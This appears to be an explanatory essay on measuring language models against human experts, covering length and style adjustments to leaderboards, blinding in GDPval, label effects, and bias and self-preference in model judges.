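- The next term is for length. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts them on a common scale. The function tanh then flattens large differences. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a difference of two becomes 0.96, so the second adds much less than the first. The coefficient φ is separate for each tested model.
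- γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects this pairing. The baseline might be especially good at coding, for example.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry does not change older scores. The last step is to set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

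length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

Suppose a model has a strength advantage of 0.2, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer, and instruction difficulty makes no difference. The fitted win rate is σ(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 69%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.2), or 55%. Like an ordinary win rate, the adjusted rate is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the two sides turns 55% into 45%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lack these properties.

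As a test, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points, but its adjusted score by only 10. The remaining gap may mean that the correction is too weak, or that the concise answers left out something useful. Nobody scored the answers' content separately, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

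The adjustment also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (P = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not adjust its votes for length at the time. The improvement therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than people did, but it does not suggest that the adjusted score measures quality alone.

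### How cutting answers short can raise a score

Dubois and colleagues guard against a truncation trick in which a developer keeps a model's best answers that are about as long as the baseline's and cuts all the others to a few characters. The short answers lose and the full-length ones win, so a regression links losing to shortness and predicts that the model would win often if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

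Their defence is regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ. It makes the regression explain losses by the model's general weakness first, and by length only for losses that weakness doesn't explain. The penalty reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of unmanipulated models. It did not remove the advantage completely, since the manipulated score was still more than three times the raw score.

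People can produce the same pattern without trying to cheat. Suppose a clinician answers 60 of 100 questions in full and wins half of those comparisons. On the other 40, the clinician doesn't know the answer, writes "see your doctor" and loses. The raw win rate is 30%, but an unpenalised regression would predict 50% at equal length. If the clinician would win 10% of the other 40 when required to write longer answers, the correct figure is 34%. A penalty would lower the regression's estimate, but nothing in the data shows how strong the penalty should be.

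### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's adjustment is for human judges and covers formatting as well as length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 article from the group that ran the leaderboard, describes a Bradley-Terry regression with four added features: answer length in tokens (words or parts of words), and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each feature starts as a proportional difference:

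(feature of A − feature of B) ÷ (feature of A + feature of B)

LMSYS measured the length difference between two answers as the difference in their token counts divided by the sum. This is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalised the features so that their coefficients could be compared. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time if the models were otherwise equal.

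These coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists and the number of lists partly stood in for length. The choice of features also changed the rankings:

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
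| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart after the adjustment. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For instance, explaining a reasoning problem step by step may make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

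Arena's site gives the same explanation as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang do in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They called the method a first step and expected to revise it, and Arena's 2026 leaderboard has newer models and different votes, so these coefficients are not a reliable guide to it.

### Two medical tests from 2026

Style control seemed to matter much less when the judges were clinicians. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous models. The ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, although Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first place and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third.

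Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. In the full regression, the coefficient for length was 0.118 (95% interval −0.073 to 0.322). Wu and colleagues conclude that length doesn't contribute meaningfully once other factors are controlled for. That seems too strong, because the interval includes not only zero but also Arena's length coefficient of 0.249, which comes from a similarly scaled feature. Bold text had a clear positive association with winning (0.631), while lists had a negative one (−0.399).

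Despite the correlation of 0.96, the adjustment changed the size of the gaps between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 257 points before the adjustment and by 161 afterwards. The ratings are uncertain by roughly 50 points either way, but the estimated lead shrank by more than a third while the order of the two models stayed the same. When one model is compared with one human baseline, the gap is the whole result, so a stable ranking among models offers little reassurance that the adjustment would leave that result unchanged.

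Some clinicians explained their choices. About a third of the 153 explanations mentioned depth and detail, and fewer mentioned accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the explanations mentioned presentation and clarity. In these cases, length and formatting probably contributed to some of the qualities the clinicians valued.

The other test was whether clinicians' preferences are a good guide to safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons between models by at least 736 clinicians, who also rated answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to 2. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing harmlessness rating (−1 or −2) 18.0% of the time. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received one 7.2% of the time. The models did not all answer the same cases, so these rates are not a fair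 comparison of the two.

A better test compares the two ratings that the same clinician gave to a pair of answers. In 46.0% of 5,168 such comparisons, the clinician did not rate the preferred answer as safer than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, so the clinician had to decide on other grounds. Clinicians preferred the answer they had rated more harmful in only 4.0% of cases, and the one they had rated less accurate in 2.1%.

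Elhassan and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win and that "surface" features predicted votes slightly better than safety ratings did. On a measure of fit from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction), surface features scored 0.588 and safety ratings 0.551. But the surface features included the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, which most people would count as quality. The two sets also overlap in much of what they predict, since all the features together scored only 0.731, far less than the sum of the two scores. These figures therefore don't show how much length alone influenced the votes.

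The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Adjusting clinicians' votes for style could leave the models in much the same order even if clinicians pay too little attention to safety when they vote. Adjusting for length would not correct for that inattention. Elhassan and colleagues instead reversed a vote when the clinician had rated the rejected answer as more accurate or less harmful, which changed the order of the models considerably. Their method requires separate quality ratings, but it does not assume that length is worthless.

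### Applying the adjustment to human answers

With one human baseline and one model, the result can depend heavily on the functional form, which is the assumed shape of the relation between length and winning. Suppose every human answer has 50 words. The model wins 70% of comparisons when it writes 150 words and 80% when it writes 250. Three common ways of measuring the difference in length fit these results perfectly but make very different predictions for a model that writes 50 words:

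| Measure of the difference in length | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|
| Difference in words | 58% |
| Proportional difference, as in Arena | 32% |
| tanh of the difference ÷ 100 words, similar to AlpacaEval | 23% |

The first would suggest that the model writes better answers than people, and the other two that it writes worse ones. All three also assume that extra length either always raises judges' approval or always lowers it. If judges have an ideal length in mind, as the patients who rated answers about weight-loss surgery did, their approval rises up to that length and then falls, which none of these measures can represent.

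The example gives such different results because it contains no answers of similar length. This is less of a problem for leaderboards, where some models write more than their opponents and others write less. In March 2024, average answer lengths among the models at the top and bottom of AlpacaEval's leaderboard ranged from 478 to 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. In the Reddit study, the middle half of the physicians' answers ran from 17 to 62 words and the middle half of ChatGPT's from 168 to 245. A regression on such data would still produce a win rate at equal length, but that figure would depend mostly on the assumed relationship between length and preference. Gemini's answers in the therapist study would be better suited to this adjustment, since the human answer was longer in about one in six random pairs.

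Researchers who control the model can collect more useful data by prompting it for answers of several lengths, as Dubois and colleagues did. In *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human healthcare provider had. This makes the answers closer in length, but it doesn't show how well the provider would have done with more words.

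Many statistical programs standardise a variable by subtracting its average, which changes what zero means. In Arena this hardly matters if either model is equally likely to appear first, because the average length difference is then close to zero. But if researchers always subtract the human answer's length from the model's, and the model writes 159 more words on average, zero on the standardised scale will mean 159 extra words. Setting the length term to zero would then leave the model's usual length advantage in place. Dubois and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the average.

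A hidden cause of both length and quality is harder to adjust for. It could be the writer's knowledge or effort, or the difficulty of the question. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated physicians' answers to harder questions as more complete and closer to the ideal length than physicians' answers to easy ones. If physicians write longer and better answers to hard questions, they will win more often when the gap in length between their answers and the model's is small. In a regression without a measure of difficulty, those wins would look like an effect of length.

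AlpacaEval's difficulty term deals with part of this problem, but Dubois and colleagues could estimate it because more than 120 models had answered every instruction. The Reddit study had three votes on one pair of answers to each question, which isn't enough to tell whether the physician lost because the question was hard, the answer was short or the answer was wrong. The researchers would have needed a separate measure of difficulty, such as ratings from physicians who had not seen either answer, or several physicians' answers to each question.

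## Blind judging and the cues that reveal the author

Length and formatting can also affect a preference test by revealing who wrote the text. Suppose specialists compare two unlabelled answers about glucose monitoring. One contains a typing error and the abbreviation "pt" for patient, while the other has neat headings and ends with an offer of further help. Most readers could probably tell that the second answer came from the model.

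Blinding removes the effect of a stated label, but judges can still guess the author if something in the texts gives it away. Researchers therefore have to test whether judges can identify the author without the label.

### The same texts under different labels

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one short story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 different styles. Haverals and Martin (2026) used it in *The Human-Authorship Halo* to measure how much labels matter. They chose 30 exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain version of the story in the same styles.

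They then randomly assigned 556 people to see the pairs with no labels, with true labels, or with the GPT-4 and Queneau labels swapped. Each person judged five pairs, choosing the version that better captured the style. Thirteen language models did the same task.

| Judges | Chose GPT-4's text, no labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
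| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The label effect is the difference between the results with reversed and true labels. People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they saw no labels, but had no clear preference when they saw the true labels.

The effect on the models was about two and a half times as large, and all 13 models favoured texts labelled as human-written. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may react differently. In a second experiment, 14 models judged stories written by all 14 models, each paired with Queneau's version, and the label effect was 25.8 points. The bias was therefore not specific to GPT-4's writing.

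Labels influenced the models' choices even where the models could have checked the answer. One exercise bans the letter "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, but GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time with true labels and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human-written, 18% of the time compared with 39% under true labels, but only about 30 people saw each version of the labels, so this drop may be due to chance.

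The original labels named Queneau, a celebrated author, and GPT-4, so some of the effect could have come from Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label crediting an "award-winning AI". The effect was about as large both times. But only models judged these versions, so Queneau's name may still explain part of the 13.7-point effect among people, even though most of them did not know the book.

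### Differences that remained between the paired texts

Each pair shares a story and a style, but nobody edited the texts to make them alike in other ways. Haverals and Martin measured five surface features:

| Feature | Average difference, GPT-4 minus Queneau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 8.7 | −20.8 to 38.3 |
| Sentences | −1.5 | −6.2 to 3.3 |
| Words per sentence | −3.7 | −11.7 to 4.2 |
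| Letters per word | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| Lexical diversity | 71.4 | 46.5 to 96.3 |

Lexical diversity here is roughly how many words a text runs before it repeats itself too much. It was the only feature with a consistent difference, and GPT-4's text scored higher in 26 of the 30 pairs. A judge who always guessed that GPT-4 wrote the text with the higher score would therefore have been right 87% of the time. A classifier could use this difference, but readers may not notice it.

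The average difference in length is small, but the differences within pairs can be large. In one exercise Queneau's version has 432 words and GPT-4's has 135, while in another Queneau's has 111 and GPT-4's has 273. Such differences may have influenced which text people preferred, but they can't explain the label effect, because the same pairs appeared under all three conditions.

The people who saw no labels also saw no mention of AI in the task, so they had little reason to wonder whether a machine had written one of the texts. Judges who know they are comparing a person with a model are more likely to look for clues to who wrote each text.

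### How GDPval compares professionals with models

*GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is harder to blind because its outputs include slides, spreadsheets and videos as well as text. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the expert's deliverable. At least three people reviewed every task.

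The published results come from 220 of these tasks, half of which take an expert five hours or more. OpenAI collected three outputs per task from each model and had three other experts in the occupation compare each output with the human deliverable. This produced 1,980 comparisons per model, which took more than an hour each on average. The person who produced the human deliverable had also written the request and knew exactly what was required, which probably favoured the human side.

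Agreement between graders was 71%. The researchers counted a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Two graders who picked winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 71% is only moderate agreement. It also does not show that the blinding worked, because graders would agree more often if they all recognised the model's work and marked it down.

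In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders therefore preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's only 15.1% of the time, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more of the comparisons were ties. The win rate without ties would show whether it did, and the research group Epoch AI charts that rate by default on its page about the benchmark.

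For its next model family, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation that gives each model an Elo rating. These ratings show how models compare with one another, and OpenAI's table has no rating for a human. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that made the adaptation, rated the later GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between the two, but the gap doesn't show how often either would match a professional.

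### Could the graders tell?

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says the graders did not know which deliverables came from AI, but *GDPval* acknowledges in a footnote that graders may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content or style of the outputs.

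Leaving the style alone is defensible because it is part of what a client would receive, but deleting the word "Grok" would hardly have changed the quality of the work.

*GDPval* doesn't describe asking graders to guess the source of each output, so its results don't show how often they could tell. Researchers could search the graders' written justifications for remarks about AI, but this would catch only the graders who mentioned it. In the Queneau experiment, models explained their choices in terms of the text even when swapping the labels had changed those choices, and people may do the same.

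Some models may also be easier to recognise than others. If graders distrust AI and recognise Claude's first-person phrasing more readily than OpenAI's em dashes, Claude will lose more points than an OpenAI model that does equally good work. The 4.6-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is small enough for this to matter.

### Why outputs won or lost

OpenAI's researchers grouped the graders' justifications by theme. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not fully follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a deliverable but did not provide it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy.

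Which model comes first can depend on how much graders care about presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that on plain text, where layout matters least, GPT-5 won 22% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 won 14%. Claude won 46% of the time on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The plain-text tasks came from different occupations and involved different kinds of work, so these figures don't prove that layout caused Claude's higher win rates on the other file types.

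Other experts then reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and thought about 23% were better than the human's. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker than the human's, so work that loses in this benchmark is often still usable.

### Five points from better formatting

Many of GPT-5's errors were visible on the page, so the researchers wrote a prompt telling it to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any faults. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of the model's PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate against professionals rose by about five percentage points.

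Removing the formatting faults made the work more useful, even though the underlying model had no more knowledge than before. A black square can hide a word, and a chart that runs off the slide can hide a figure, so a client who receives such a file has to repair it or send it back. By contrast, changing the bullet points or adding an attractive cover may please graders without saving anyone any work.

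The prompt may also have improved the content. In it, the researchers told GPT-5 to check each instruction against the part of the deliverable that addressed it and to avoid unnecessary words. They also tried having GPT-5 produce four versions and choose the best. A cleaner test would keep the text and figures the same and correct only the formatting.

Graders could separate usefulness from appearance by estimating how long each deliverable would take to make usable. An accountant might need a minute to fix a misaligned column and an afternoon to fix a wrong formula.

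Growth in model use is a rough outside check on whether higher scores reflect usefulness. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that larger gains on the benchmark went with faster growth in business use of its most advanced models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 types of department. With so few points, a 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. People could also use a model more because its work looks better.

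### Testing whether blinding held

The obvious way to test blinding is to ask judges which text they think the model wrote. If each pair contains one human text and one model text, random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. Over 200 independent random guesses, accuracy would usually fall between 43% and 57%. The range is wider if each judge makes several guesses or many judges see the same pair, because those guesses are not independent.

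Judges should guess which text in each pair the model wrote only after they have stated all their preferences, since asking earlier would encourage them to look for signs of AI in later pairs. They should also give their reasons and say how confident they are. Researchers should report accuracy for each pair as well as overall. If every judge recognises the model in half the pairs and is fooled in the other half, overall accuracy will be 50%, the same as random guessing, even though every judge has a firm belief about every text.

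If the model does much worse among judges who guessed correctly which text it wrote than among those who guessed wrongly, prejudice against AI may not be the reason. Judges may have first decided which text was better, then guessed that the model wrote the other one.

Suppose judges make 200 comparisons and choose entirely on quality. They prefer the model's answer 120 times and the human's 80 times. Apart from quality, the texts contain no clues about who wrote them. When judges are asked to guess which answer came from the model, they pick the one they liked less 80% of the time.

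| Guess | Preferred the model's answer | Preferred the human's answer | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 64 | 27% |
| Wrong | 96 | 16 | 86% |
| All | 120 | 80 | 60% |

Of the 200 guesses, 88 (44%) are correct, which is within the range expected from chance. No judge's guess affected their preference, but the model's win rate is 59 points lower among judges who guessed correctly, which could be mistaken for a large bias against AI. The same table could arise if judges guessed first and then favoured whichever answer they believed was human, and the data are not enough to tell the two cases apart. Splitting the results by guess can cause the same kind of bias as splitting the civics students by their later interest in politics.

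Perceived quality also complicates the simpler test of accuracy. If judges in the example had preferred the human's answer 120 times instead of 80, the same assumption would have made 56% of their guesses correct. In a large enough study, this would be significantly better than chance, even though quality was the only cue in the texts. This may partly explain why, as *GDPval* reports, people can more often distinguish the work of weaker models from a professional's.

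One remedy is to have a separate group guess who wrote each output and explain how they could tell. Their explanations help separate clues to authorship, such as "it calls itself Grok", from judgments of quality, such as "it got the tax rate wrong". Their guesses can't have influenced the main group's preferences, but the guesses may still reflect quality.

Researchers can also measure the effect of believing something about the author by assigning labels at random, as Haverals and Martin did. Their results give a rough idea of how much damage guessing could do. Suppose that people in a blind test react to their own guesses as strongly as they would to a label, and that a share *a* of them guess correctly whatever the quality of the text. Then:

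share choosing GPT-4's text = *a* × 47.8% + (1 − *a*) × 61.5%

If half the guesses are correct, the result is 54.7%, close to the 55.3% that people gave without labels. It falls to 51.2% if three quarters are correct and to 47.8% if all are. Perfect recognition would lower GPT-4's result by about seven points compared with random guessing. The drop would probably be smaller in practice, because people are less sure of a guess than of a label. Graders of legal briefs or nursing plans may react to AI more or less strongly than readers of literary exercises, so a study in those fields would need to measure its own label effect.

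## Telling quality apart from a bias for or against human text

Hiring experts to compare thousands of outputs is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Haverals and Martin found that such judges react strongly to labels, but removing the labels does not make their choices fair. If a model judge prefers a model's answers about glucose monitoring to a specialist's in 80% of pairs, the model's answers may be better in 80% of pairs, or they may be better in only half and the judge may favour the way models write. The win rate is the same in both cases, so researchers need a separate measure of the answers' quality.

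### Products, abstracts and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) used human judges as that measure. They collected descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own versions. The same models then judged unlabeled pairs of one human text and one model text, recommending one product, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy. Human judges made the same kind of choice, but only for pairs in which the model text came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

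| Texts | Model that wrote them | Model judges chose the model's text | Human judges chose the model's text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues define AI–AI bias as the gap in the last column. By that definition, the bias is very large for products, moderate for abstracts, and present for films only when GPT-4 wrote the summaries.

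The researchers tried to give both versions the same content. For products, GPT-4 listed the facts in the human description without the promotional wording, and each model wrote from that list. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract. The researchers also told them to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise the models' abstracts were two to three times as long. The film summaries are less comparable, since the models had to write from memory, given only a title and a year. A judge may have preferred one summary because it described a different part of the plot.

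Each model judge judged every pair in both orders, but this does not fully remove the effect of order. A judge that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model's text in 90% of the remaining cases, will choose the model's text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time. The model judges' preferences may therefore be stronger than the table suggests.

The human percentages come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text. They could say they had no preference, whereas the models had to choose. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, included "no preference" answers in the total, which lowers the human percentages. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, people chose the model's text 114 times, the human text 100 times and neither 35 times. That is 46% for the model with the undecided answers included and 53% without them.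 If the final article used the same calculation, its smaller gaps are partly due to how these answers were counted.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but studies published in 2026 report similar gaps. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but a model judge rated them far below GPT-5.2's drafts for overall usefulness (Elo ratings of 310 and 2,490). In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers rated unlabelled human and AI stories about equally good on most measures. A model judge strongly favoured the AI stories. Its scores for the two groups differed on all 11 measures, and on several it gave every AI story full marks.

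### What human judges can establish

Calling the gap a bias assumes that human judges measure the quality that matters. Laurito and colleagues reason that any good ground for preferring a model's prose should influence people too, so human preference sets an upper limit on how much of the models' preference is deserved. The weakness of this premise is easier to see when the gap is written out in full:

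gap = (model judges' rate − deserved rate) − (human judges' rate − deserved rate)

The deserved rate, which nobody knows, cancels out, but the human judges' own bias stays in the result. If the model's texts deserved to win 50% of the time, and model judges chose them 70% of the time and people 40%, the gap would be 30 points. Only 20 of those points would come from the model judges, and the other 10 would come from people undervaluing the model's writing.

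Human judges can also create a gap just by making mistakes. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate degrees and expertise in computing compared pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed with one another 58% of the time and with a model judge 68% of the time (95% interval 54% to 80%). If each person independently picks the better report with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% when p is 70%. Even a perfect judge would then agree with each person only 70% of the time.

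Errors of that size could explain some of the gaps that Laurito and colleagues found. Suppose GPT-4's abstract was better 78% of the time, which is how often the model judges chose it, and people picked the worse abstract 30% of the time. People would then choose GPT-4's abstract 0.78 × 70% + 0.22 × 30% = 61% of the time, which matches the observed rate. By the same calculation, if GPT-4's film summary was better 70% of the time, people would choose it 58% of the time, which also matches. The 30% comes from a different task, so this shows only that the gaps could arise without any bias. Random mistakes pull a rate towards 50%, so they can't explain why people chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time when the model judges preferred them.

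The choice of human judges also matters. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked trained writers and language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of blind comparisons, while lay judges preferred the AI's. A model judge that chose the AI's text 60% of the time would look heavily biased compared with the experts, but perhaps not compared with the lay judges. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing 62% of the time, so they were not rejecting machine writing on principle.

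A single vote also combines qualities on which people may disagree. The raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to find scientific texts clearer and more exciting after a model had revised them. They disagreed more about trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others the revised versions. The right human judges are therefore the people whose decisions the model would make, such as shoppers for product descriptions and researchers for literature reviews. The research assistants were a convenient substitute for both groups.

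### The published exchange

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) accepted the main finding but questioned its interpretation. The judges never saw who had written a text, so they may have responded to style rather than identity. Human texts, especially by amateurs, may also be less polished than the models' texts even when the substance is the same, in which case some of the preference reflects a difference in quality. And if models learn what effective communication looks like, preferring it could be efficient rather than prejudiced.

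In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that researchers write their own abstracts carefully and that online sellers often hire professionals. They had included human judges because models might write in ways that people also find effective. They accepted that the model judges might be reacting to style, but argued that this would still be a flaw, since the style of a description is poor evidence that the product is better.

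The argument about evidence is strongest for products, where both descriptions drew on the same facts about the same item. The preprint allows that models may be "superhuman" shoppers, but it is hard to see what such a shopper could detect in two descriptions of one product. The argument is weaker for papers, because a well-written abstract is some reason to choose the paper. As the preprint also notes, an abstract is a sample of how the whole paper is written.

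The reply is less convincing on polish, because a professional can still write a worse description than a model. There is also evidence that people value the polish. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers most often preferred abstracts written by a person and edited by a model (45%), compared with 27% to 28% each for wholly human and wholly generated abstracts. Kulveit and colleagues have to rely on the 13 human judges to rule out quality as the explanation, and the researchers agree that larger and more varied panels are needed.

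For a seller who loses customers, it makes little difference whether the judges respond to the writer's identity or to the style. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because a person can adopt the style the judges prefer.

### A shared preference or a preference for one's own writing

A model judge that favours model-written text may favour all such text or mainly its own. Self-preference is the tendency of a model judge to favour its own output beyond what quality justifies. Measuring it is harder than counting how often a judge chooses itself, as this invented example shows. Each figure is how often a judge chose a model's text over a human's:

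| Judge | Model A's text | Model B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 65% |
| Model B | 70% | 55% |

Models A and B both choose A's text 15 points more often than B's, so neither favors its own text. Without B's choices, A's would look like self-preference. A also chooses model text over human text more often than B does, whichever model wrote it.

Laurito and colleagues used the same five models as authors and judges, so each kind of text gives a five-by-five table of this sort. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these tables with the following equation:

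share choosing the model's text = overall average + author effect + judge effect + γ (only if author and judge are the same model) + error

The author effect is how attractive a model's text is to every judge, and the judge effect is how much a judge favours model text in general. γ is the own-model premium that remains after accounting for both effects. In a complete table, it equals the average of the cells where a model judges itself minus the average of all the other cells. In the invented example, that is (80 + 55) ÷ 2 − (65 + 70) ÷ 2 = 0.

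Żatuchin estimated a premium of 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films. The combined estimate is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each author's "own" in all 120 possible ways. A premium at least as large appeared in 17 of them (P = 0.14). The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, so one that large is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a premium of two or three points.

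The shares in the tables varied about four times as much as they would if the 21,828 choices were independent. Analysing the choices as independent would have made the combined premium look highly significant, but precision was limited by having only five models, much as it was limited by having only nine teaching assistants in the feedback study. Żatuchin calculates that adding more models would improve precision far more than collecting more choices from the same five.

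Order effects can also hide a judge's preferences. On products, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own text over the human one about 20 percentage points less often than it chose other models' texts. This was because it decided 72% of the pairs containing its own text by position alone, compared with 26% of the others. Among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own text about two points more often than other models' texts.

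Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which has a stake in whether models share the same preferences. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation. The result also doesn't contradict the main finding of Laurito and colleagues, since every model judge still chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. But five judges could agree on those descriptions because they share a bias or because the descriptions are good. The table separates self-preference from a shared preference, but determining whether the shared preference is justified requires an outside measure of quality.

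### Questions with checkable answers

An answer key is one such measure. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks. To separate deserved from undeserved self-preference, they looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two figures for each judge:

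legitimate share = votes for its own correct answers ÷ all votes for its own answers

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answers ÷ all pairs in which its own answer was wrong

On the maths problems, the model Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 96.6% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 pairs and picks its own answer in 94 of those, as well as in four of the five pairs where it is wrong. Its legitimate share is then 94 of 98 (96%), and its harmful rate is four of five (80%). The legitimate share may reassure someone who uses the model to rank other systems, but the harmful rate should worry anyone who relies on it to catch its own errors.

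The same approach could test for a bias against human text. Researchers would show a judge pairs of solutions, one human and one from a model, with exactly one correct solution in each pair. They would then compare how often the judge wrongly chose the human solution with how often it wrongly chose the model's. This works for a calculation or a computer program. A reply to a worried patient has no answer key, though researchers may be able to check parts of it, such as a dose.

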